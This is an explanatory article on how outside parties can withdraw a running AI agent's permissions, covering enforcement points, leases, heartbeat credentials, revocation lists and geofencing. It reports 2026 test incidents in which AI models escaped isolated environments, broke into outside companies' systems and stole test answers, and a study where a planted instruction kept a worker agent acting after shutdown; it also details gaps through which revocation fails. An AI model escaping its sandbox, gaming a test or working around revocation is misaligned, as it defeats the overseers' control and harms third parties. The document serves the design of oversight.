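# External revocation of AI agents' permissions

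## What it means to withdraw an agent's permissions from outside

External revocation occurs when someone other than an AI agent or its user withdraws one of the agent's permissions, such as permission to spend money, run code, drive on certain roads or use a particular AI model. A regulator, the organisation that runs the agent, or a company whose services the agent needs may be able to do this while the agent is still working, in response to conditions that have changed since it started.

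People already have permissions withdrawn from outside, as when a bank freezes a payment card or an aviation authority closes airspace to pilots who have done nothing wrong. Agents are a harder case because software lacks most of what restrains a person. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an employee with both the means and the formal right to do something may still hold back, because it looks wrong in the circumstances or needs a superior's approval. Organisations rely on that restraint when they delegate. They can build some of it into software, such as a rule that a second person must approve an action, but they cannot deter an agent with the threat of a damaged career. If conditions change, someone outside the agent may therefore have to change what it is allowed to do.

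### What an agent can do and what it may do

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) narrows this to software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in some environment. Revocation matters most for the subset of AI systems that act through tools or machinery with little or no step-by-step human approval. A tool here is any software that lets the model act on its surroundings, such as a web browser or a payment service.

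Suppose an agent buys supplies for a hospital, and the supplies manager asks it to keep the storerooms full. The agent may spend up to $10,000 per order. It works out what is running low, then has one sub-agent search suppliers' catalogues and another place and pay for the orders. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so the manager is the purchasing agent's user, and the purchasing agent is the user of its two sub-agents. The hospital, which deploys the agent and keeps it running, is the operator.

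The $10,000 limit is part of a permission, which is an authorisation to take a kind of action within stated limits. The ordering sub-agent is still able to enter $50,000 in a form. If the limit appears only in the sub-agent's instructions, it holds only when the sub-agent follows them correctly. For the limit to hold even when the sub-agent errs or disregards its instructions, something outside it, such as the hospital's payment system, has to check each order and reject any above the limit. A place where this happens is called an enforcement point.

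An agent's permission can also shrink while its ability stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owners tested and approved it on certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and the quality of market data. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the owners no longer have grounds for letting the agent trade alone, even though its model, strategy and login credentials have not changed. Shajari tested the idea only in trading, against a simulated broker, but nothing in the reasoning is specific to finance.

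### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a good deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

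Their five levels are named after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical agent that has a fixed model, fixed tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and screen control) and a single request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can still do |
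|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Leaves the planning to the user; suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand | Run the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit; the two divide the tasks and work in parallel | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and expertise | Pause the agent, comment and request changes |
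| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker, such as a login screen | Approve or reject consequential actions; supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report without asking anything | Read the activity logs; press an emergency off-switch |

("Operator" at level 1 means a user who drives the work, not the organisation that deploys the agent.)

The model is the same in every row, and only the point at which the user comes in changes. Developers choose that point. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy even if it is very capable, and a mediocre agent can have high autonomy if its task is simple enough. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, at least in principle. However, the five scenarios are sketches rather than test runs, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability can influence autonomy.

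*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test for measuring autonomy that has some trouble separating it from capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more and more help from a user until the agent reaches a set score, and assigns a level based on the help it needed. An agent that waits because its developer told it to and an agent that gets stuck because it isn't capable enough would both fail the unaided run. This is a problem with the measurement rather than the distinction, which other researchers have taken up. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, adopts the five levels and traces their lineage to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

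If someone can set an agent's level of autonomy, someone can also lower it later. The hospital agent is at about level 4 because it turns to the manager only when it is stuck. If it were now required to ask before every order, it would have the same model and tools but much less freedom.

The framework's levels describe only the user and the agent, though. Outside parties hardly appear, except in a proposal for autonomy certificates, which a third-party body would use to cap the level at which an agent may run. This omission matters more at higher levels, because at level 1 a user is present to notice that a payment has failed and find another way, while at level 5 the agent has to cope alone with whatever it has lost.

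### Other ways for an agent to stop

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission before it would have ended by itself. Permissions also end, and agents stop, for many other reasons. For example, if a hospital authorises an agent to buy until 31 December and that date passes, the permission has expired. When the switch-holder, the party able to make the withdrawal take effect, intends to give the permission back, "suspension" is the better word.

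An agent can also decline to act while it still has permission. During a hacking exercise in 2026, an internal Anthropic research model broke into a real company's application, concluded that its target was not part of the exercise, and stopped, although nobody had withdrawn its permissions. This good outcome may have been lucky, because when Anthropic reran the model from points along the same transcript, it usually went on attacking. That is a reason to want a check that does not depend on the agent's own judgement.

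At level 5, the user's only control is a stop button that shuts off all of the agent's activity. The supplies manager could press it, but may be asleep, may not know that anything has changed, or may have their own good reasons for wanting the deliveries to continue.

Shutting down a whole model goes further than any of these. After its models carried out an intrusion during a test, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Doing the same to a model in public use would stop every agent running on it, whatever each one was doing. A means of stopping a whole system is called a kill switch, and it is the bluntest form of revocation. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the idea to industrial safety, where automatic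 systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect hazardous conditions.

### Four parties who could each take something away

External revocation differs from a plain off-switch in three ways. A party other than the user or the agent holds the power to revoke. A change in conditions triggers the withdrawal, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. The agent may also lose only some of its permissions.

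Feldgoise and colleagues note that the party with technical control over a shutdown mechanism may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. A switch-holder may also have no technical control, only the power to order another party to act, as is usually the case for regulators.

Partial revocation can take many forms. For the trading agent in a disrupted market, Shajari lists smaller position limits, mandatory human approval, or a restriction to making recommendations. Commercial products offer similar options. MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", a Salesforce product mentioned in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account.

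In the hospital, at least four parties outside the pair of manager and agent could each remove something:

- The hospital itself runs short of cash, and its finance office cuts the limit from $10,000 to $2,000 an order. The agent goes on buying gloves and syringes but can no longer order a $6,000 patient monitor.
- A medical-device regulator finds a fault in one make of infusion pump and forbids hospitals to buy it. The agent loses a single product. The regulator never touches the software; the hospital has to block the item.
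- The payment company detects a wave of fraud among its customers and suspends all automated payments. The catalogue sub-agent carries on as before, while the ordering sub-agent can fill a basket but not pay for it.
- The company that supplies the AI model learns of a security flaw in the model's code-running feature and turns the feature off for everyone. The agent loses the scripts with which it forecast demand.

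The agent did nothing wrong in any of these cases, and nobody consulted the supplies manager. The four parties also don't coordinate, so the agent could lose two of these permissions on the same afternoon, and those it has left might not be enough to do anything useful. For example, an agent that can choose goods but not pay for them keeps running but can't restock the storerooms as supplies run down.

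Delegation also creates a timing problem. Suppose the main agent passes a $6,000 order to the ordering sub-agent, and a minute later the finance office cuts the limit to $2,000. The order is an in-flight action, begun before the revocation and not yet finished. Shajari describes the same situation in trading, where an agent's approved order waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit shrinks. If the software that processes the queue treats everything in it as already approved, it will carry out an order that the agent no longer has permission to make. The revocation delay is the time between the decision to revoke and the last action taken under the old permission. It may be long even when the revocation looks immediate to the finance office.

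In Shajari's account, an agent's authority shrinks when the grounds for it weaken and recovers when new evidence restores those grounds, up to a ceiling that the agent's principal has set. At the hospital, the limit could return to $10,000 once the cash shortage has passed.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models reached the internet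 through a misconfiguration and broke into the systems of three organisations. A search in August turned up a fourth case. Meta said that month that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

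These incidents were not strictly failures of revocation, because nobody had given the models permission to enter those systems and so there was none to withdraw. They do show how much a model can do without permission when no enforcement point limits its access. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machine it ran on was connected to the internet.

They also show how long an agent can work before anyone outside notices. Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and that the earliest incident dates from January, seven months before the company found it. People who can revoke an agent's permissions have no reason to do so if they don't know what it is doing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but runs this long without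 a human turn come close.

Two days after OpenAI's statement, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let homeland security officials order AI companies to shut down dangerous models (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Other proposals followed. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. All three questions matter to the hospital, because it would lose its purchasing agent if an official ordered the underlying model offline over an attack somewhere else.

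## How a permission is taken away from a running agent

When the hospital's finance office cuts the spending limit to $2,000, the purchasing agent's sub-agents already hold credentials, some of its orders are waiting in a queue, and others have reached suppliers. The finance office could tell the agent about the new limit, change what the payment system accepts, let the agent's authorisation run out, or notify every service the agent uses. These methods differ in how quickly they take effect and in which computers must be in contact for them to work.

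### Why telling the agent to stop is not enough

A language model receives its instructions as text, mixed in with the web pages, emails and tool results it reads while working. The model will usually obey a message such as "stop ordering", but to do so it has to reach the message, understand it and rank it above everything else it has read. In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that a prompt can express what an operator wants but cannot enforce it, because anyone who writes the data a model reads can also influence the model.

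In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) compared filters with credential checks in agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After the operator had shut down the main agent, a worker agent received input containing a planted instruction to carry on. When the only protection was a set of filters running alongside the model, the worker made 20 more tool calls. When each call also needed a valid credential, the worker still tried to continue, but all ten of its attempts failed. A newer model might be less likely to follow the planted instruction, but the credential check works the same way whether or not the model follows it.

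An operator might instead press "cancel" in the agent framework, the software that runs the model and passes its requests to tools. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether such controls do what their names suggest in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework, and found failures in all six. The tests used small fixed programs with no AI model, so the failures came from the frameworks themselves.

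Five of the frameworks can pause a sensitive action until a person approves it, but in all five the pause held back only the branch that had asked for approval. If the agent had started another action in the same step, that action went ahead during the pause, and a person who then rejected the plan was too late to stop it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 actions scheduled alongside an approval request took effect while the request was still open. None of the 694 actions scheduled for later did.

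The results on cancellation are more directly relevant to revocation. In every framework, at least one ordinary kind of tool could finish its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. Some reported that time had run out but still let the action take effect, while the OpenAI kit did not allow a timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt. This variation suggests that developers could fix many of the problems.

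It is less clear how often these flaws do harm. In ten tasks that Khan wrote to make the approval failure possible, GPT-4o produced the necessary combination of actions in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. In more realistic customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the flaw did not show up. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action going through while a person was deciding.

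*Airlock* (2026), a comparison of stop controls in agent software, reports that an agent that receives a cancellation under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, only has to try to carry it out. Even a stop that works can leave the model misinformed. In one system described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), when a stop happened to close an open approval request, the model was told that the request had been refused, although nobody had refused it.

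### A check before every action

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that sits between the agent and whatever the agent can change. An action with an outside effect can proceed only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate holds an action while a decision is pending, blocks it after a rejection, blocks duplicates, and blocks all further actions once someone has cancelled the run. It blocked every failure Khan had measured and added about one millisecond per change.

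This works only if every action passes through the gate. Khan had the operating system refuse any network connection from the agent's tools that bypassed the gate. This covers emails and payments, but a file that another program later acts on needs separate protection. Silverlock recommends enforcing the rules both in the software that handles tool calls and at the network, so that if one has a bug, the other still enforces them. Both should refuse anything the rules do not expressly allow.

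An enforcement point also needs a way to recognise an outdated approval. Shajari uses a version number that goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. Each approval carries the number that was current when the agent received it. If an order approved under version 41 leaves the queue when the current version is 42, the enforcement point rejects it, and the agent may apply again under the new limits.

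In Shajari's trading tests, when the market moved into unfamiliar conditions, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost its right to trade with real money. When the market returned to normal, the agent got its authority back under a new version number. The gateway rejected an order approved before a cut in authority, and the simulated broker never received it. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority.

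Comparing two version numbers took less than a tenth of a microsecond, and working out the agent's new authority took about 3.6 microseconds. Those timings exclude networks, databases and the broker, which would account for nearly all the delay in a real system. The test also stopped at a local gateway. If the agent's authority changes after the gateway checks an order but before the broker acts on it, the order goes through unless the broker makes the same check.

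When an enforcement point checks every action, revocation takes effect at the next check, whatever credentials the agent still holds. The enforcement point must be able to reach the system that stores the current permissions, or else keep a copy that someone updates. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, checks each action twice, once when the system approves it and again just before execution. If the second check uses a stored copy of the revocation records, the operator must limit how old the copy can be.

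### Leases and short-lived tokens

Asking a central server about every action takes time, and an outage at that server stops everything. Many systems therefore give the agent a token, a piece of data signed by its issuer that states what the holder may do and until when. A service can check the signature and expiry time on its own, so tokens are quick to use. They are also hard to withdraw, because the service has no reason to ask the issuer whether the permission still stands. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that revoking a token may be impossible if the receiver can validate every part of it alone.

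The usual approach is to make the token a lease, which expires after a short time unless the issuer renews it. Gray and Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, an access token typically lasts 15 to 60 minutes, according to Deochake. The issuer has to be reachable only at renewal. It revokes the permission by refusing to renew the token, but any token already issued keeps working until it expires.

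Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, documents a "kill switch" for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that issues its tokens, all by hand. After that the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but the ones it has remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Okta says that no violation or odd behaviour triggers the switch automatically, and advises customers who need a fast response to set up alerts and written instructions for their staff.

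How long could an agent continue in the worst case? Suppose the finance office decides at noon to withdraw the purchasing agent's permission. The decision takes some time to reach the server that issues leases, and just before it arrives, the agent renews. The new lease runs its full length. Moments before it ends, the agent starts one last action, which takes a while to finish. So:

worst-case revocation delay = lease length + propagation time + time to finish in-flight actions

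An agent that takes two actions a second could take up to 7,200 more actions before a one-hour lease expires (2 × 3,600 seconds), or 600 before a five-minute lease expires (2 × 300). If the decision to revoke takes 30 seconds to reach the issuer, the agent could take another 60 actions in either case. These are worst cases, because a decision is equally likely to arrive at any point in a lease, so on average about half the lease remains.

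An agent on a five-minute lease renews twelve times an hour, instead of once on a one-hour lease, so a company with 10,000 agents would have about 33 renewals a second instead of about three. *SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, describes the same trade-off between revoking credentials in an acceptable time and not overburdening the issuer. Short leases also make agents more vulnerable to outages. If the issuer went down for ten minutes, every agent on a five-minute lease would lose its permission, compared with about one in six on a one-hour lease.

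Counting actions treats them all alike, though. Thousands of catalogue searches after a revocation may do no harm, while a single payment could. An operator can give the agent a long lease for searching and still check every payment.

### Revocation lists

An issuer can also publish a list of the credentials it has withdrawn. Websites and organisations have long handled digital certificates (signed statements of identity) this way. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* (2024) describes two versions. In one, the issuer signs and publishes a list of revoked certificates that have not yet expired, and each service looks up the certificate it has received. In the other, the service queries an online responder, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

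A service that uses a published list needs a recent copy, while one that uses a responder needs a working connection when it checks. Either way, revocation makes an already issued credential useless at any service that checks up-to-date records.

Revocation lists can be well out of date. According to *zk-X509* (2026), most certificate issuers update theirs about every 24 hours, and some Korean ones take up to 72. A service may hold a copy that is still officially valid but predates the revocation. This schedule might be tolerable for certificates that last a year or more, but an agent can do a lot in a day.

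### Pushed notices

The switch-holder can notify services that a permission has been revoked instead of waiting for them to check. The OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online identity, approved the final version of its Shared Signals Framework on 2 September 2025. The framework sets out how one system, the transmitter, sends signed security notices to others, the receivers. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes it and two companion specifications as the first global standards of this kind.

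One of the companions, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec*, 2025), defines the notices that matter most here. They include a "session revoked" event, which a transmitter sends to notify receivers that a particular login session is no longer valid. The profile covers ["human or robotic users"](OpenID Foundation), so it can apply to agents.

The transmitter can push notices to the receiver, or the receiver can regularly check for new ones. Either way, the two systems must be able to reach each other. A token already issued stops working only at services that receive the notice and act on it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design for agent logins in which the notice also triggers the destruction of the cryptographic keys the agent uses to prove its identity.

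A delivered notice does not necessarily stop anything, however. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The transmitter queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway that guards a tool starts refusing the agent.
6. The agent's actions stop having effects.

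They then built a system in which stage 4 succeeded and stage 5 partly failed. Two receivers each served four gateways, and the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation looked complete to the sender. Of 225 calls in total, 112 came to its four gateways, which let them all through. The result was the same in each of 60 rounds.

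The test is useful because it showed that nothing in the sender's records revealed the problem. The count of 112 calls does not measure how often notices fail in practice, because the researchers decided in advance how many calls would go to the disconnected gateways. In a further test, an AI agent chose its own actions across ten file and database tasks. When the notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls and 145 changes.

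One remedy is to wait for confirmation from the enforcement points. In Silverlock's design, an agent that asks for sensitive data does not get it until every enforcement point has adopted the tighter rules and confirmed the new version. This suits restrictions that the operator planned beforehand, because the data can be withheld until they are in place. The finance office has nothing to withhold from an agent that already has everything it needs to place orders.

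### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can notify an unreachable gateway of a change. Deochake's system does not need to reach it. Every ten seconds, the parent agent, which delegated the work, signs a short message called a heartbeat, and its sub-agents must attach a recent one to each request. A service checks the heartbeat's signature and age with a stored key and its own clock, without contacting anyone. If the operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop, and the sub-agents' existing credentials stop working once the last heartbeat is too old.

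Under the recommended settings, services accept a heartbeat for the rest of its ten-second period and for the three periods after that. A sub-agent can therefore continue for at most 40 seconds, plus any error in the service's clock. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

In a test with five worker agents, workers with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent's shutdown. At that rate they would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. With a shorter setting, workers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, shutting down the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

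Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which comes from comparing 40 seconds with a full hour. Against a five-minute credential the improvement is 7.5-fold. For an agent taking two actions a second, the designs compare as follows, before adding propagation time and in-flight actions:

| Design | Longest use of an outdated permission | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| Check before every action | None | 0 |
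| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 80 |
| Five-minute lease | 5 minutes | 600 |
| One-hour lease | 1 hour | 7,200 |
| Revocation list updated daily | 24 hours | 172,800 |
| Revocation list updated every three days | 72 hours | 518,400 |

The table omits pushed notices because their delay depends on delivery. The delay may be a second or two if delivery succeeds, but otherwise it lasts until the token expires.

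Heartbeats only work if the parent can reach its sub-agents, and lost heartbeats can lock out agents that nobody meant to stop. In a simulation where a tenth of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when the maximum age was 30 seconds and 1.11% when it was 10 seconds. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow will accept old heartbeats for up to 70 seconds. If someone steals the parent's signing key, they can produce heartbeats indefinitely, so the operator has to notify the services over the network after all.

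A missing heartbeat also disables a whole credential. If the hospital wanted to stop the ordering sub-agent from paying while still letting it look up prices, it would have to give the sub-agent a separate credential for payments.

### When the agent has passed its work on

By the time the finance office revokes the purchasing agent's token, the agent may have given the ordering sub-agent a token of its own, scheduled a job for the next morning and sent an order to a supplier. The revocation may affect none of these, because the sub-agent's token is a separate credential, the scheduler may not check permissions again before running the job, and the supplier has already accepted the order. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that software may automatically retry a request whose outcome is unknown, and so repeat an action after the permission for it has been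 revoked.

Computer scientists studied this problem well before AI agents. In 2001, Åsa Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices, giving eight types. The first choice is whether a revocation affects only the person who received the permission or also everyone they passed it on to. The second is whether it also affects the same permission if the recipient got it from another source. A weak revocation leaves that grant in place, while a strong one removes it if the other source's authority came from the revoker. The third is whether to delete the permission, which lets someone else grant it again, or add an explicit prohibition that overrides other grants.

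The finance office would want the lower limit to apply to the sub-agents too, and it might want a prohibition so that no other department restores the old limit by accident. But if the ordering sub-agent also buys medicines for the hospital pharmacy under a separate budget, shutting down everything below the purchasing agent would stop those orders too.

*VERA* (2026) deals with this case by revoking a single link in the chain of delegation. An agent loses access only if it has no other valid source of authority, and this applies even when the links cross between organisations. Withdrawing either the finance office's authorisation or the pharmacy's leaves the sub-agent active, but withdrawing both must stop it. A system that works out each revocation separately and adds up the results will wrongly leave it active. The internet's main standards body, the IETF, hosts a 2026 draft that proposes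 "real-time cascading revocation" for credentials delegated to agents.

Permissions are harder to control when agents can copy or modify themselves. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two successors. If each inherits the original permission, together they can spend 200. A copy that was offline during a revocation might later present its old authorisation, and restoring an earlier version of the agent could bring back a withdrawn permission. Their system keeps a central ledger of every generation, divides the budget instead of copying it, and refuses descendants of a revoked agent the next time they try to act. It made the expected decision in all 64 test runs, but like any such system, it can only control actions that pass through its checks.

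All this determines which agents may continue, but it does not account for work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter standard called root-scoped quiescence. An authorisation meets this standard when no service can accept a new action that depends on it, and when there is a record of every such action that services had already accepted. Work that depends on a different authorisation may continue.

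Their procedure begins by retiring the authorisation in a central ledger, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any action relying on the retired authorisation, and reports what it accepted before the fence was in place. A shared sub-agent that also has authority from another source can continue only after formally switching to that source. Finally, a coordinator checks the messages that services have sent one another against those received. Without this check, an order could go unnoticed even if both services reported truthfully, because the sender could report an empty outbox just before sending the order and the recipient could report an empty inbox just before it arrived.

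Zhu and Wang tested 17 scenarios on a local system with harmless simulated actions. In two, the worker process acknowledged a cancellation but its action still went through. Retiring the authorisation without installing a fence also failed to stop an action that was already scheduled. When the authorisation was retired and a fence was installed, the system rejected the late action, including after a restart and when a second process was working from out-of-date records. All 17 scenarios ended as the researchers had specified, but none involved an outside company's service.

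The procedure depends on cooperation from every service that might still act. Zhu and Wang show that if the hospital's supplier offers no way to query an order, block it or confirm that it has expired, nobody outside can reliably tell a finished job from one still waiting to run. Their system then reports the revocation as "indeterminate", however much time has passed.

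## Which changes of conditions can trigger a withdrawal, and what geofencing shows

Before a permission can be revoked, a person or a program has to notice that conditions have changed and decide that the permission should end. The conditions a permission depends on make up its context, which can include place, time, weather, an emergency, the user's identity and the purpose of the task.

*Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, requires a company to describe in advance the roads and conditions its cars can handle, known as the operational design domain. The company must list conditions in which the cars cannot drive reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice or construction zones, and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside the areas it has disclosed. It must also explain what a car does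 if it meets such conditions. One option is to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state required when an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip.

The hospital's purchasing agent has a context too, although perhaps nobody has written it down. Its $10,000 limit made sense while the hospital had enough cash, the manager who gave the instructions still worked there, and the agent was buying supplies for patients. The limit doesn't include these conditions, so the payment system will keep accepting $10,000 orders after any of them changes.

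### Three tests of a usable trigger

A trigger is a change in context that leads to a withdrawal. Even an important change is usable as a trigger only if it is observable, hard to fake, and precise enough not to affect bystanders.

A trigger is observable if the switch-holder or the enforcement point can detect it. When a regulator publishes a list of faulty infusion pumps, the hospital's payment system can look up each pump before it pays. But it has no similar list for detecting that the manager has begun ordering equipment for a friend's clinic. Sometimes only the switch-holder can observe a trigger. For example, a government issued an order on Anthropic's models in June 2026, and nobody else could check its trigger.

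People will try to fake a trigger to stop a machine they dislike, or hide one to keep a machine they profit from running. Faking a trigger can be cheap and require no hacking. In 2023, activists stopped robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

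Precision is harder to achieve than it looks, because most of the time nothing is wrong. Suppose a program watches the purchasing agent for signs that someone has stolen its login. It catches 99% of the hours in which a thief is active and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours. If a thief is active in one hour out of 1,000, then 100,000 hours will contain:

- 100 hours with a thief, of which the program catches 99
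- 99,900 ordinary hours, in which it raises 999 false alarms

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are genuine. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent ask the manager before it pays, but probably not if each alarm shuts the agent down. The precision a trigger needs therefore depends on how much it restricts the agent.

A false alarm can also be dangerous. In October 2021, the driving system in a test car from the driverless-car company Pony.ai turned itself off, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's account, a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. No outside party triggered the shutdown, but one acting on an equally unreliable signal could cause the same kind of crash.

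Here is how some possible triggers do on the three tests:

| Change in context | Observable? | Hard to fake? | Precise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device crosses a mapped boundary | Yes, from its satellite position | Partly; someone can forge the position signal | To within several metres, less so among tall buildings |
| Official declares an emergency | Yes, once the message arrives | Only if the recipient can verify the sender | As precise as the area and duration the official chooses |
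| Weather turns bad | Yes, from sensors and forecasts | Fairly, if several sources agree | Varies; fog can cover one street and not the next |
| Roadworks begin | Often only on the spot | No; anyone can put out cones | Yes, if the vehicle recognises them |
| Someone else takes over the user's account | Partly; a login identifies an account, not a person | No, if the thief has the password | Yes; it affects one account |
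| Task no longer serves its original purpose | Rarely | No; anyone can state a false purpose | Poor, because others must guess at it |

Location does well on these tests, which helps explain why people have used geofences longer than any other automatic trigger. A geofence is a boundary on a map that changes what a device may do when the device crosses it.

### Boundaries built into drones and scooters

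DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, began building geofences into its aircraft in 2013. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map. Its motors would not start inside a restricted zone, such as the land around a major airport's runways, and if it flew up to the edge of one, it stopped in the air. In less sensitive zones, pilots could unlock the aircraft through a verified account by confirming that they had permission to fly.

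Because the check ran on the drone, it worked without a network connection. It also had to allow for distance. A drone flying at 15 metres a second that needs three seconds to detect the boundary and stop, with a position error of up to five metres, needs a margin of:

5 m + (15 m/s × 3 s) = 50 m

A pilot who stays 30 metres outside the real boundary has done nothing wrong but is still inside the margin. A narrower margin would let some drones cross the boundary. Every geofence for moving machines involves this trade-off, and faster machines need wider margins.

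In January 2025, DJI removed its hard blocks in the United States. It replaced its own map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the former no-fly zones became warning zones, where pilots see an alert they can dismiss. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

DJI handed control back to pilots mainly on the argument that they should decide where to fly, since the FAA holds them responsible for this and does not require manufacturers to build in geofences. A geofence can also detect a drone's location much more easily than whether the pilot has a good reason to fly there. The hard blocks therefore stopped people who had official permission to fly, including emergency crews, until DJI had processed a request to unlock the aircraft.

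The effect of the change is hard to measure. Airline pilots report drones near their aircraft, but investigators often can't confirm the sightings, and there is no public count of the take-offs the old system blocked. In the best-known accident of that month, a drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. The change did not cause this collision, which happened on 9 January, four days before DJI's announcement, when the hard blocks were still in place.

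DJI stopped enforcing airspace closures. A pilot still learns that the airspace is closed, just as a language model can read that it should stop placing orders, but nothing outside the pilot prevents the flight.

Rental scooter companies in many cities take a milder approach, using geofences to lower a scooter's top speed in crowded areas. This is a simple form of partial revocation, since the rider can continue at a lower speed. An error also does less harm than it would with a full stop, although a scooter that slows suddenly because its location is wrongly recorded as the next street can still surprise its rider. Showing that scooters obey these limits does not show whether the limits reduce injuries.

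### Emergency zones for driverless cars

A map loaded in advance cannot show a fire that started ten minutes ago, so California lets officials create temporary zones for driverless cars. The state legislature passed the law, AB 1777, in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about the cars. The relevant section, Vehicle Code 38751, took effect on 1 July 2026.

In the text published by FindLaw, an "emergency geofencing message" directs an autonomous vehicle to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency, defined as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. Dispatchers, police officers and first responders are among those who may send one. They can use any commonly available means of communication and identify the area by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary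 description, so a phone call that names a street corner could be enough.

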